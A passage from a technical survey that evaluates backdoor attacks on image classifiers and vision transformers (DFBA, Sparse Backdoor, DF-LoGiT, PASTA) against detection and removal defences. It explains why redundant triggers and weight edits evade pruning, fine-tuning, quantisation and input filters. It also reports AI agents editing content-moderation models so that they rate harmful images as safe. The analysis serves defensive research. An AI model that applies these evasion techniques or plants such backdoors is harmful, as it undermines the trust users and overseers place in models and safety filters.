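The evidence on handcrafted backdoors comes from Hong and colleagues, who compared accidental triggers in poisoned and edited models. Their results for fully connected networks support the idea that direct edits leave fewer shortcuts. In the convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the trigger search did about as badly on poisoned models as on edited ones, so that result is weak evidence that handcrafting caused the poor performance.

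DFBA poses a more basic problem for the search. As long as an input doesn't activate the hidden chain, the edited model is equivalent to a clean one with a few neurons missing. If small changes to a picture also leave the chain inactive, the gradient at that picture is the same as in that clean model and contains no information about the trigger. The search would have to find, by chance, a pattern that activates the chain before it could improve on it. This follows from the network's design and doesn't require a co-occurrence trigger. It doesn't guarantee that DFBA evades every defence, and Choudhary and colleagues describe DFBA's guarantees as limited to specific named ones.

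The broadest test is the one that Choudhary and colleagues ran on their own Sparse Backdoor. They used three network designs, including a small vision transformer, and three sets of pictures, which makes nine configurations. For each they built ten backdoored models and ten clean references. A reference has the same random noise added to its weights as a backdoored model but no backdoor, so a detector can't succeed just by noticing the noise. They then measured each detector's distinguishing advantage:

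advantage = |share of backdoored models flagged − share of clean references flagged|

A perfect detector has an advantage of 1. A detector that flags 40% of the backdoored models sounds moderately useful, but if it also flags 30% of the clean ones, its advantage is only 0.1. The mean over all nine configurations and three detectors was 0.12. Adding up the models from all nine configurations shows more clearly what happened:

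| Detector | Backdoored models flagged (of 90) | Clean references flagged (of 90) | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 | 0.21 |

Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing here. It flagged one more clean model than backdoored models, but its mean advantage is still 0.14 because the definition takes an absolute value, which makes every chance difference positive. If a detector flags a third of all models at random, its flag rates on two groups of ten will differ by roughly 0.17 on average. With groups this small, the expected result of random guessing is therefore well above the 0 that Choudhary and colleagues give.

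FeatureRE flagged 57 of the 60 small convolutional networks, whether or not they were backdoored, and none of the other 120 models. Its fixed threshold of 80% may partly explain this, because the method doesn't adjust when every network of a given kind passes the threshold, or none does. In its developers' own main comparison, FeatureRE was right at least 93% of the time on poisoned ResNet-18 models, a design that Choudhary and colleagues also used.

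UNICORN flagged more backdoored models than clean ones, 28 to 15, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. Among the vision transformers trained on traffic signs, it flagged five of ten backdoored models and no clean ones. But overall it missed two-thirds of the backdoored models and flagged a sixth of the clean ones, so it is not much use to someone deciding whether to trust a downloaded model.

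These poor results are due partly to the type of trigger, not only to the backdoor's origin. The Sparse Backdoor's trigger is a faint change spread over the whole picture, and Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that Neural Cleanse can also miss spread-out triggers in poisoned models.

### Triggers that occur naturally in clean models

Many of the false alarms above probably come from natural triggers, which are small patterns that make a clean model assign most pictures to one class, although nobody planted them. A natural trigger may arise because a class has a compact and distinctive feature, so that a patch with the right colours or texture outweighs the rest of the picture. A search that looks only for small, effective patterns cannot distinguish natural triggers from planted ones.

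Wang, Yao and colleagues found something similar in their backdoored face-recognition model, which had 1,283 classes. Neural Cleanse flagged the true target and 23 classes that had no backdoor. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of the classes, or 29, would be flagged by chance. But no classes were flagged in the clean version of the same model, so chance doesn't fully explain the false alarms. Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that the extra alarms are still useful because the flagged classes are easier to attack. Patching them lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

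Choudhary and colleagues measured this more directly in the Sparse Backdoor experiments by applying each trigger to the original model, before any edit. On vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 18.6% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 35.5 points over ten runs, so it must have worked very often in a few of them. The average was 28.6% on small convolutional networks trained on house numbers, and below 3% in most of the other configurations. The attack optimises its trigger against the model's unmodified early layers, and the result is sometimes close to a natural trigger, which works without any change to the weights.

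A defender can reduce false alarms by making the search stricter, but will then miss more backdoors. In one experiment with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, Wang, Mei and colleagues varied how far FeatureRE could alter a picture. At the strictest setting, it flagged no clean models but missed two backdoored ones. At the loosest, it caught all 20 backdoored models but also flagged three clean ones.

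A natural trigger is still a weakness, since anyone with the weights can run the same search and use what they find. Whether someone planted the pattern may not matter to a downloader who only wants a robust classifier, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether a publisher's file has been tampered with, and they can't tell from a reconstructed trigger alone.

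## Can pruning, fine-tuning or quantisation remove an implant without finding it?

A defender who can't reconstruct a backdoor's trigger can still try to disable the backdoor. Pruning deletes some of the model's neurons, fine-tuning trains the model further on clean images, and quantisation stores the weights with less precision. Defenders hope that each change will harm the backdoor more than it harms the model's normal work.

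A downloader who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether pruning, fine-tuning or quantisation has removed a backdoor. They have to rely on experiments in which researchers planted the backdoor themselves, mostly through training rather than by writing it directly into the weights.

### Deleting idle neurons

In BadNets, triggered images activated neurons that were otherwise idle. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built a defence on this. They reasoned that a network can learn a backdoor without getting worse at its task only if it has capacity to spare, and that the backdoor will occupy the spare neurons. The defence has four steps:

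1. The defender runs clean images through the model and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. They delete neurons one after another, starting with the least active, and measure accuracy as they go.
3. They stop when accuracy has dropped by a set amount, which was 4 percentage points in the original tests.
4. They fine-tune the pruned model briefly on clean images.

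Fine-tuning alone can fail because a neuron that outputs zero on every clean image has no effect on the clean loss. Its gradient is zero, so training leaves its weights unchanged. On a speech-recognition model, fine-tuning alone reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 43.5%, while the full procedure reduced it to 2%.

Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built such an attack by pruning a network's idle neurons, training the backdoor into the neurons that remained, and then restoring the pruned ones as decoys. When they pruned a face-recognition model with this backdoor, its accuracy fell below 23% before the attack stopped working. But fine-tuning can change neurons that the backdoor shares with clean images, and pruning followed by fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate to 0%.

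The results were weaker on traffic signs, where the success rate fell from 99.1% to 28.8% for the ordinary backdoor. That attack was easier, since any wrong label counted as a success. Across all the tests, the full procedure lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg allow for an attacker who sets weights by hand, but they tested only backdoors learned in training. They concede that an attacker might find starting weights from which fine-tuning reaches a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor.

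### Deleting sensitive neurons

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for neurons that are easy to disturb. Their method multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ are small and can differ between neurons. It then searches for the values that most reduce the model's accuracy on clean images. With these changes, backdoored networks lost accuracy sooner than clean ones, and they assigned most of the images they misclassified to the target class, even though no image had a trigger. Wu and Wang think the changes activate neurons that normally respond only to the trigger.

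To decide which neurons to delete, the method gives each one a mask value m between 0 and 1 and minimises

α L(m · w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b)

Here w and b are the weights and biases, L is the loss on clean images, and the maximum is over all permitted values of δ and ξ. The first term keeps the model accurate, the second keeps it accurate under the worst small disturbance, and α sets the balance between them. The defender deletes every neuron whose mask ends up below a threshold. The network in these tests, a ResNet-18, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons to mask, so a small set of images is enough to fit the masks.

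Wu and Wang compared several defences against six poisoning backdoors, using 500 clean CIFAR-10 images each time. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 97.6% of the time on average.

| Method | Average accuracy lost | Average attack success left | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 3.5 points | 12.4% | 47.2% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 7.0 points | 3.0% | 10.2% |
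| Fine-Pruning | 2.0 points | 21.3% | 65.4% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5 points | 1.2% | 4.0% |

Adversarial neuron pruning did best on both measures. The first two rows compare fine-tuning at two learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Doubling the rate removed about three quarters of the remaining attack success but also doubled the loss in accuracy.

The method may work less well on an edited model, because it changes weights only in proportion to their size. Suppose a clean image contributes +1 to a neuron's total and the bias is −6, so the total is −5 and the neuron is off. If the defender can change weights and bias by up to 20%, the total rises to −3.6 at most, and the neuron stays off. An attacker who sets the weights and bias directly can keep the total well below zero in this way. Changes in earlier layers might still add up to enough to turn the neuron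 on, so this would need to be tested by experiment. Shen and colleagues cite the method but did not try it on DF-LoGiT.

### Pruning without any images

Both methods so far need clean images. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses only the weights, so a defender who has nothing else can use it. It works on channels, the outputs of the individual filters in a convolutional layer. A channel's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the channel can amplify a change in the image. A small trigger has to produce a large effect, so the channels that respond to it should have high constants.

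The exact constant is hard to compute, so Zheng and colleagues use an upper bound. For channel k in layer l it is

σ(wₖ) × σ(W₁) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁)

where wₖ is the channel's own weights, W₁ to Wₗ₋₁ are the weights of the earlier layers, and σ is the most that a set of weights can stretch any input. All channels in a layer share every factor except the first, so the defender only has to compare σ(wₖ) within each layer. The method deletes any channel for which this value exceeds the layer's mean by more than u standard deviations. If the mean is 2, the standard deviation 0.3 and u is 3, the cut-off is 2.9.

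In a ResNet-18 with a poisoning backdoor, the channels that changed most when the trigger appeared usually had abnormally high bounds. Zheng and colleagues report that deleting such channels greatly reduced the success of a range of attacks, with negligible loss of accuracy. They left out attacks that flip individual bits of the stored weights.

There is less reason to expect outliers in an edited model. Hong and colleagues kept their handcrafted changes within each layer's existing range of values. The formula also covers chains of convolutional and fully connected layers, whereas DF-LoGiT detects its trigger in attention heads.

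All three methods need the backdoor's neurons to differ measurably from the rest, and poisoning often makes them differ. Choudhary and colleagues cite *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), by Xu, Liu and colleagues, as evidence that poisoning attacks can leave separable signatures inside a model. They add that attacks designed to avoid this rely on heuristics for their stealth and have no formal guarantee of it.

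### Fine-Pruning on a DF-LoGiT checkpoint

Shen and colleagues ran Fine-Pruning on the DeiT-Small checkpoint with the two-of-three trigger that they had used for Neural Cleanse. They gave the defender 15 clean images per class, or 15,000 in all, and used another 35,000 to measure the result. Few downloaders have that many labelled images. They also pruned the MLP blocks of all 12 layers, whereas the original method prunes a single layer.

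They ranked all 18,432 MLP neurons by activity and deleted them in batches of 0.5%, least active first, until accuracy had dropped by more than 4 points. By then they had deleted 644 neurons (3.49%), and accuracy had fallen from 78.88% to 74.36%. The two neurons that the backdoor depends on were not deleted. In the same order, the first-layer neuron that combines the evidence ranked 1,535th of the 1,536 in its layer, and the last-layer neuron that shifts the [CLS] state ranked 1,523rd in its layer.

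After brief retraining, accuracy was 79.55%, close to the unedited model's 79.83%. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time with all three patterns and 92.51% of the time with two, down from 98.30% before the defence. In a separate run, Shen and colleagues pruned 7% of the neurons without retraining. Accuracy fell to 57.26%, but the success rate with two patterns rose slightly, to 99.81%.

The two rankings are odd because these neurons are supposed to stay off until enough of the trigger is present. The way Shen and colleagues measured activity probably explains them. By their description, they took each neuron's value before the GELU function and averaged its absolute size over clean pictures. A neuron that is firmly off has a large negative value before GELU, so this measure counts it as highly active, even though GELU turns that value into almost zero before it reaches the next layer.

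The original method ranks neurons by their value after the non-linear function, where such a neuron would look idle. The two neurons might have been among the first it pruned, and Shen and colleagues' ablations suggest that losing either one would almost completely stop the attack. They don't report this ranking. Their result is therefore good evidence against the version of Fine-Pruning they ran, but weak evidence that the implant would survive the original method.

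The retraining was also very mild, with one pass through the 15,000 pictures at a learning rate of 0.00001. That is a thousandth of the lower rate in Wu and Wang's comparison, although pretrained transformers often need smaller steps than small convolutional networks. Pruning alone had not reduced the success rate for two patterns, so the retraining probably caused the drop of about six points. Stronger fine-tuning might reduce the success rate further, but Shen and colleagues did not test it.

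Fine-tuning on clean pictures would have to remove an implant indirectly. A neuron that is firmly off on those pictures gets almost no gradient from them, with either GELU or ReLU, so its own weights would hardly change. Fine-tuning could still disturb the attention heads that detect the patterns or the middle layers that leave the flag unchanged.

### Handcrafted backdoors, DFBA and the Sparse Backdoor

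DFBA's design suggests that pruning and fine-tuning would have opposite results. Fine-tuning on images that don't activate DFBA's chain of neurons produces no gradient for the chain, so its weights stay the same unless the defender uses weight decay. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero, so it would slowly shrink the chain's weights too.

Pruning should work much better against the basic form of DFBA. The chain's neurons output zero on clean images, so they rank last by activity, and deleting one of them breaks the chain. In a variant whose neurons also respond to some clean images, those neurons would rank higher and the backdoor could survive.

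It is harder to predict whether these defences would remove handcrafted backdoors. Hong and colleagues chose their edits partly to withstand fine-tuning. A defender could delete the neurons they used with little harm to the model. But unimportant neurons can still be active on clean images, and Fine-Pruning would leave those in place.

Choudhary and colleagues tested directly whether fine-tuning removes the Sparse Backdoor. They fine-tuned the edited models for 20 epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.01, using between about 390 and 730 clean images. They retrained only the fully connected layers, where they had made their edits. A real defender wouldn't know to focus on those layers. The last column of the table gives the same trigger's success rate on the original model, which is the rate to expect if the backdoor were completely removed.

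| Images and network | Attack success before | After 20 epochs | On the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 99.5% | over 99% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 99.6% | over 99% | 18.6% |
| House numbers, small convolutional network | 75.5% | 71.1% | 28.6% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
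| House numbers, vision transformer | 95.5% | 63.6% | 0.4% |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional network | 75.0% | 4.9% | 11.6% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% | 2.8% |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | 70.8% | 56.2% | 1.2% |

Choudhary and colleagues call fine-tuning inconsistent, and the table supports this. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from the small convolutional network for traffic signs and nearly removed it from the ResNet-18 for house numbers. In the vision transformers, the attack still worked more than half the time on all three datasets. The type of network doesn't fully explain the differences, since the small convolutional network kept its backdoor on CIFAR-10.

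The edit reduced the small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 80.2% to 74.1%, and a single epoch of fine-tuning brought it back to 79.1%. A defender who checked only accuracy would think the repair had worked, but the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues nevertheless want more research on removing backdoors without finding them, which theorists have also pursued.

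### Rounding the weights

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a small number of permitted values, 256 at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. Many people already do this to save memory, so as a defence it would take them no extra work. It could remove a backdoor that depends on fine differences between weights, but it is less likely to remove one made of a few large changes.

In November 2026, Dabholkar and colleagues tested quantisation on six of the vision-language models that their AI agents had edited. Four moderate content, and the backdoor makes them rate a harmful picture as safe. The other two read text in images, and the trigger makes them output a string chosen by the attacker. The researchers quantised each model to 4 and to 8 bits and tested it on 50 samples. They also measured agreement, the share of clean inputs on which the edited model gave the same answer as the unedited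 model at the same precision.

| Model and the agent that edited it | At 4 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2, Opus 5.5 | Attack success 100%, agreement at least 98% | Attack success 100%, agreement 98% |
| ShieldGemma 2, Mythos 5.2 | Rated every input as safe | Attack success 3%, agreement 89% |
| QwenGuard, Opus 5.5 | Attack success 0%, agreement 98% | Malformed answers, agreement 0% |
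| QwenGuard, Mythos 5.2 | Malformed answers, agreement 0% | Malformed answers, agreement 5% |
| PaliGemma, Opus 5.5 | Attack success 96%, agreement 74% | Attack success 0%, agreement 39% |
| Qwen2-VL, Opus 5.5 | Attack success 0%, agreement 78% | Attack success 0%, agreement 2% |

Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that quantisation either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model's normal behaviour. Most of these results fit that conclusion, but two don't. QwenGuard as edited by Opus lost its backdoor at 4 bits and still agreed with the clean model 98% of the time. ShieldGemma as edited by Mythos came close to the same outcome at 8 bits. So quantisation can work, but a defender can't tell in advance which models it will work on. An attack success rate of 0% also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In Qwen2-VL at 4 bits, the attacker's string no longer appeared, but the trigger still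 corrupted every answer.

Quantising to 8 bits often did more damage than quantising to 4, even though 8-bit rounding is finer. The unedited models worked at both precisions, so Dabholkar and colleagues attribute the damage to the edited weights. A likely mechanism is that an extreme weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group, because the group shares one scale set by its largest weight. If the largest weight is 0.5, the steps at 8 bits are about 0.004 wide. If an edit puts a weight of 50 into the group, the steps grow to about 0.4, and every ordinary weight below 0.2 in size becomes zero. The software they used typically applies one scale to a whole row of weights at 8 bits but to small blocks at 4 bits, so an extreme weight would affect more of the others at 8 bits.

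If this is right, the models that quantisation ruins are of some use to a defender. A checkpoint that works at full precision but produces nonsense at 8 bits is suspicious, and an audit of the file can also reveal unusual weights of this kind.

### Backdoors that persist in cleaned models

Even a low attack success rate after cleaning doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked inside models that other researchers' defences had apparently repaired. They first identified the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model. Then they compared how those neurons behave on triggered images in three models: the backdoored one (A), the same model after the defence (D) and a clean one (C). With S for the similarity between two models in a given layer, their backdoor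 existence coefficient is the average over all layers of

(S(D, A) − S(C, A)) / (S(A, A) − S(C, A))

The coefficient is 0 if the repaired model behaves like the clean one and 1 if it behaves like the backdoored one. Suppose that in some layer the clean model has a similarity of 0.4 to the backdoored model, and the repaired model has a similarity of 0.85. A model's similarity to itself is 1, so the layer's value is (0.85 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.75. Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient stayed high across several attacks and defences, even when the attack success rate had fallen almost to zero.

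They then searched for small changes to the original trigger that would make it work again, and found them for a wide range of attacks and defences. The search succeeded even when the attacker could only send queries to the repaired model, or had to prepare the new trigger on other models. Small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can also fool a clean model, which makes some of this success less surprising. The coefficient is more direct evidence that the old backdoor is still there, but a downloader couldn't calculate it, because that requires the trigger and a clean model for comparison.

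These experiments used learned backdoors, but the DF-LoGiT test supports the same conclusion. After Fine-Pruning, two patterns sometimes failed to activate the implant but three always succeeded, so the attacker could overcome the partial repair by adding a third pattern.

Fine-tuning can activate a backdoor instead of removing it. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) and *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues) describe learned backdoors that are inactive in the published checkpoint and start to work only after the user fine-tunes it on clean data. Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model should therefore repeat their checks afterwards.

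## Do defences designed for vision transformers stop an implant?

A defender who isn't sure they have removed a backdoor can still try to stop it from working when a triggered picture arrives. Two defences designed for vision transformers take this approach. Patch Processing deletes or shuffles parts of the picture and checks whether the label changes. The other, which later papers call BDVT, finds the region that influences the label most, blacks it out and classifies the picture again.

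Both defences check individual inputs while the model is in use. They don't change the weights or test whether a checkpoint contains an implant.

### How Patch Processing works

In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) found that a vision transformer lost little accuracy on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs even when they deleted almost half of each picture. A small trigger in one corner, however, became much less reliable after they deleted only a few pieces. For triggers blended into the whole picture, shuffling the pieces sharply reduced accuracy, but the trigger mostly kept working.

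The defence uses both effects:

1. The defender takes a set of clean pictures (fewer than 1,000 in the original tests) and cuts each one into a grid of cells. They delete a random selection of cells many times over and count how often the label changes. They then do the same with shuffled cells.
2. They set two thresholds from these counts, usually the 90th percentile for deletion and the 10th percentile for shuffling.
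3. Every new picture goes through the same trials. The defender rejects it if deletion changes its label unusually often or if shuffling changes it unusually seldom.

The defender doesn't need to know which kind of trigger the attacker chose. In tests on poisoning backdoors with a small corner trigger, the defence detected 90.1% of triggered pictures on CIFAR-10, 94.9% on traffic signs and 95.8% on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet. For a trigger that imitates a faint reflection, it detected 84% to 91% and wrongly flagged 4% to 17% of clean pictures.

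The false alarm rates for the corner trigger were 0.5% on CIFAR-10, 1.2% on traffic signs and 35% on Tiny ImageNet. Doan and colleagues write that false alarms stay below 3% for vision transformers, which doesn't fit the Tiny ImageNet figure. Of the three datasets, Tiny ImageNet is the most similar to ImageNet, which was used to train many commonly downloaded models.

The number of classes and the difficulty of the pictures could matter so much because they may affect how many label changes a defender has to tolerate on clean pictures. Suppose the trigger fits inside one cell and each trial deletes 10% of the cells, so that the trigger survives 90% of the trials. Over 20 trials, the probability that the label changes at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A defender who rejects a picture after a single change will catch most triggers, but that rule is only practical if clean pictures almost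 never change their label. If clean pictures are less stable and the defender has to tolerate six changes, the chance of catching this trigger falls to about 0.2%.

### Patch Processing on a DF-LoGiT checkpoint

Shen and colleagues tested Patch Processing on the same two-of-three DeiT-Small checkpoint they had used for Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning. They used only the deletion half of the defence, because their trigger consists of small patches. Their grid had 64 cells of 28×28 pixels, and each pattern lay inside a single cell.

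They first measured how often the attack still worked after one random deletion. If each pattern survives with probability p, the chance that enough of them remain is

- p² for a picture with two patterns, since both have to survive
- 3p²(1 − p) + p³ for a picture with three patterns, since either exactly one is lost, which can happen in three ways, or none is

When the defence deletes 10% of the cells, p is 0.9, and the formulas give 81% and 97.2%. The measured rates were 81.08% and 97.60%. The match holds for heavier deletion too:

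| Cells deleted | Clean accuracy | Two patterns, predicted | Two patterns, measured | Three patterns, predicted | Three patterns, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.03% | 81.0% | 81.08% | 97.2% | 97.60% |
| 20% | 76.51% | 64.0% | 63.01% | 89.6% | 89.69% |
| 30% | 74.91% | 49.0% | 49.10% | 78.4% | 79.03% |
| 40% | 72.49% | 36.0% | 34.98% | 64.8% | 64.08% |
| 50% | 69.56% | 25.0% | 24.62% | 50.0% | 50.11% |

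The formulas treat the cells as independent, but each trial deletes a fixed number of them. Accounting for this exactly removes most of the remaining difference. For instance, with 32 of 64 cells deleted, the probability that two given cells both survive is (32/64) × (31/63), or 24.6%.

Deletion therefore stops this backdoor only when it happens to hit the patterns. The calculation does not depend on how the backdoor got into the weights, so a backdoor learned from poisoned data would give the same figures if it followed the two-of-three rule as reliably.

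Shen and colleagues then ran the filter with 20 trials per picture, deleting 10% of the cells each time. The 90th percentile for clean pictures was six label changes, so the filter rejected any picture with more than six. This gave a false alarm rate of 9.04%.

A picture with two patterns loses the backdoor's label in about 19% of trials, or 3.8 out of 20 on average. The binomial distribution gives a 5% to 7% chance of more than six changes in 20 trials, depending on whether the calculation treats the cells as independent. The filter caught 6.15% of these pictures, and the attack success rate after filtering was 93.14%. With three patterns, the label changes in only 2.8% of trials, and the chance of more than six changes is below one in a million. The filter caught none of these pictures, so the attack success rate remained 100%.

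The filter was therefore more likely to reject a clean picture than a triggered one. Even a filter that caught every triggered picture would be hard to use at this false alarm rate. If one picture in 10,000 carried the trigger, 100,000 pictures would produce about 9,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. The number of alarms would not indicate a backdoored checkpoint either, because a threshold at the 90th percentile produces a similar number in a clean model.

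Shen and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell from 78.88% to 76.07%, and they describe the second figure as the accuracy on pictures that pass the filter. That description can't be right, because it would require the filter to reject correctly classified pictures amounting to 9.7% of the total, and the filter rejected only 9.04% of all pictures. The figure makes sense if each rejected picture counts as a mistake.

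The filter's high threshold, which comes from the instability of ordinary ImageNet pictures, contributes more to its failure than the co-occurrence trigger does. By the same arithmetic, the filter would catch an implant with a single pattern even less often, about 0.2% of the time, because only one cell has to survive.

### How BDVT works

*A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024), by Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, starts from a difference between vision transformers and convolutional networks. Maps of the image regions that contributed most to a model's answer highlighted the trigger in the transformers, but usually not in the convolutional networks.

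For a transformer, the map combines the attention weights of all layers and uses gradients to emphasise the attention that matters for the predicted label. BDVT adds up the map's values inside a sliding window, blacks out the part of the image with the highest total, and runs the model again. The defender uses the label from this second run. Unlike Patch Processing, BDVT needs no threshold and raises no alarm.

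The main test used a poisoning attack in which the poisoned pictures have correct labels and never show the trigger. Each looks like the target class, but the model's internal features for it resemble those for a triggered picture from another class. The trigger was a 30×30-pixel patch. BDVT worked best when its black square was the same size, though squares from 10 to 70 pixels wide all helped.

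| Network | Attack success before BDVT | After BDVT | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| CaiT, a deeper transformer | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 74.2% |
| ResNet50, convolutional | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| VGG16, convolutional | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |

The attack trained only the classifier head, so the attention layers that located the trigger were unmodified. This is encouraging for a defender because it shows that the attention map can work even when an attacker leaves those layers unchanged.

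BDVT was much less effective against a trigger that slightly warps the whole picture. It reduced that attack's success on ViT-Base from 41.8% to 36.0%, while blacking out a random region alone reduced it to 39.6%. Subramanya and colleagues got better results by blacking out or dropping influential regions during training, which a downloader can't do.

### BDVT on a DF-LoGiT checkpoint

On the two-of-three implant, BDVT cut the attack success rate with two patterns from 98.30% to 14.38%, but with three patterns the rate was still 98.82%. Accuracy fell by only 0.30 points.

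Shen and colleagues recorded how often the black square touched a pattern, and these rates explain both results. In pictures with two patterns, the square missed both 12% to 15% of the time, or 14.3% on average. The attack's remaining success rate was almost the same, so the backdoor failed nearly every time the square touched a pattern.

In pictures with three patterns, the square touched one 59.5% of the time and missed all three 40.5%. If the two patterns left after a hit work 98.3% of the time, the expected success rate is 40.5% + 59.5% × 0.983, or 99.0%, close to the measured 98.82%.

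These figures also show that the map can locate the trigger of a weight-level implant. The square covers less than 2% of the picture, and a randomly placed one would touch either of two such patterns at most about 11% of the time, whereas BDVT's did so 86% of the time. A pattern can reach the [CLS] token only through attention, so it leaves a trace in the map even when the model has been edited directly. BDVT still failed because the implant had a spare pattern.

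Shen and colleagues didn't test BDVT on their single-pattern implants. If the map located a single pattern about as often as it located one of two patterns, BDVT would stop most of those attacks.

### Masking several regions

The defender could black out more than one region, and would have to hide two patterns to stop a two-of-three backdoor when all three are present. Suppose the defender blacks out one region, draws a new map from the altered picture and blacks out another. If each map is as accurate as the ones in the test, the squares will hit two patterns with a probability of 0.595 × 0.857, or 51%, so the attack would still succeed about half the time. A third square would reduce the attack's success rate to about 21% if the misses are independent. They may not be, since a picture that draws attention away from the trigger once may do so again.

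An attacker could respond by adding more patterns, and the defender would have to hide another square of the image for each one. Each hidden square also removes part of the real picture, so the defender can hide only a limited number before the model loses too much accuracy.

Nobody has reported testing this on DF-LoGiT, since Shen and colleagues used a single square as the trigger. *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, 2025) reports a test on its own trained backdoor, AIBA, which adds a faint disturbance to the 24 patches of a picture that already receive the most attention. The attacker alternates between training the disturbance and training the model. The trigger is almost invisible and barely changes the attention map.

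| Patches masked | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.97% | 81.54% |
| 1 | 99.93% | 81.50% |
| 4 | 99.80% | 81.35% |
| 8 | 99.26% | 81.02% |
| 16 | 85.18% | 77.53% |

Even 16 masks leave at least eight of the 24 triggered patches visible, so this was a hard test for the defence. AIBA's trigger also sits where an ordinary picture holds its most useful information, which is why masking lowers accuracy. DF-LoGiT's three patterns are at fixed places near the edges. Hiding two or three of them should lower accuracy less, but the AIBA result is little evidence of whether it would work.

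### Weight editing or trigger design?

AIBA also defeated Patch Processing, which caught 1.7% to 3.8% of AIBA's triggered pictures while rejecting 9% to 11% of clean ones. As with DF-LoGiT, triggered pictures were less likely than clean ones to raise an alarm. But AIBA's backdoor is learned in training, so direct weight editing can't explain its result.

*PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison, because its attackers can put one or many copies of the trigger in a picture. Liu, Qiao and colleagues observed that a backdoor trained with a trigger in one patch of a vision transformer often responds to the same trigger in neighbouring patches. They strengthened this effect by training with the trigger in nine different places, so that the backdoor works with the trigger in almost any patch.

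The table compares DF-LoGiT with PASTA on a model for ten ImageNet classes. In both cases, the attacker adds more of the trigger than the backdoor needs.

| Measure | DF-LoGiT, two patterns | DF-LoGiT, three patterns | PASTA, one patch | PASTA, ten patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success after random deletion | 81.1% | 97.6% | 38.2% | 92.6% |
| Triggered pictures caught by Patch Processing | 6.2% | 0% | 31.4% | 1.8% |
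| Attack success after BDVT | 14.4% | 98.8% | 57.4% | 100% |

The absolute values in the columns aren't comparable because the models and settings differ. For example, BDVT lowered accuracy by 8.6 points on the PASTA model but only 0.3 on the DF-LoGiT model. But the change from a minimal trigger to a redundant one is the same for both attacks on all three measures. A trained backdoor with redundant triggers evades these defences just as an edited one does.

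An attack with a single trigger can also defeat BDVT. In Liu, Qiao and colleagues' tests, BDVT left attack success at 100% on all four datasets for *DBIA*, another trained attack. Its trigger is 48 pixels wide, and a 30-pixel square would cover only 39% of it. BDVT worked much better against a plain BadNets patch, leaving attack success between 2% and 34%.

Shen and colleagues didn't compare the edited DeiT-Small with one trained with the same patterns to have a two-of-three backdoor, so their results don't isolate the effect of editing itself. Their survival arithmetic suggests that the two models would give nearly the same results against random deletion. The result against BDVT is harder to predict, because training might make the patterns more or less prominent on the attention map.

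### Does the untested half of Patch Processing matter?

Results for Patch Processing on trained backdoors contradict each other. Doan and colleagues reported that it caught at least 90% of BadNets pictures, but Liu, Qiao and colleagues later found that it caught at most 3.4%. In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it against eight other trained attacks, and it caught at least 76% of the triggered pictures for seven and none for the eighth.

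A possible explanation is that only one half of the defence was working in the AIBA, PASTA and DF-LoGiT tests. The deletion threshold should flag about 10% of clean pictures, and the shuffling threshold up to another 10%. False alarm rates in those tests were mostly around 10%, which is consistent with one half working alone. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the rates were between 17% and 27%, which suggests that both halves were working.

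Wang, Wang and Jing report that this happened in their test because more than a tenth of their clean pictures never changed label when shuffled, which made the 10th percentile zero. A picture cannot change label fewer than zero times, so the shuffling half could never raise an alarm. The same may have happened in the PASTA tests. Shen and colleagues chose to leave out shuffling.

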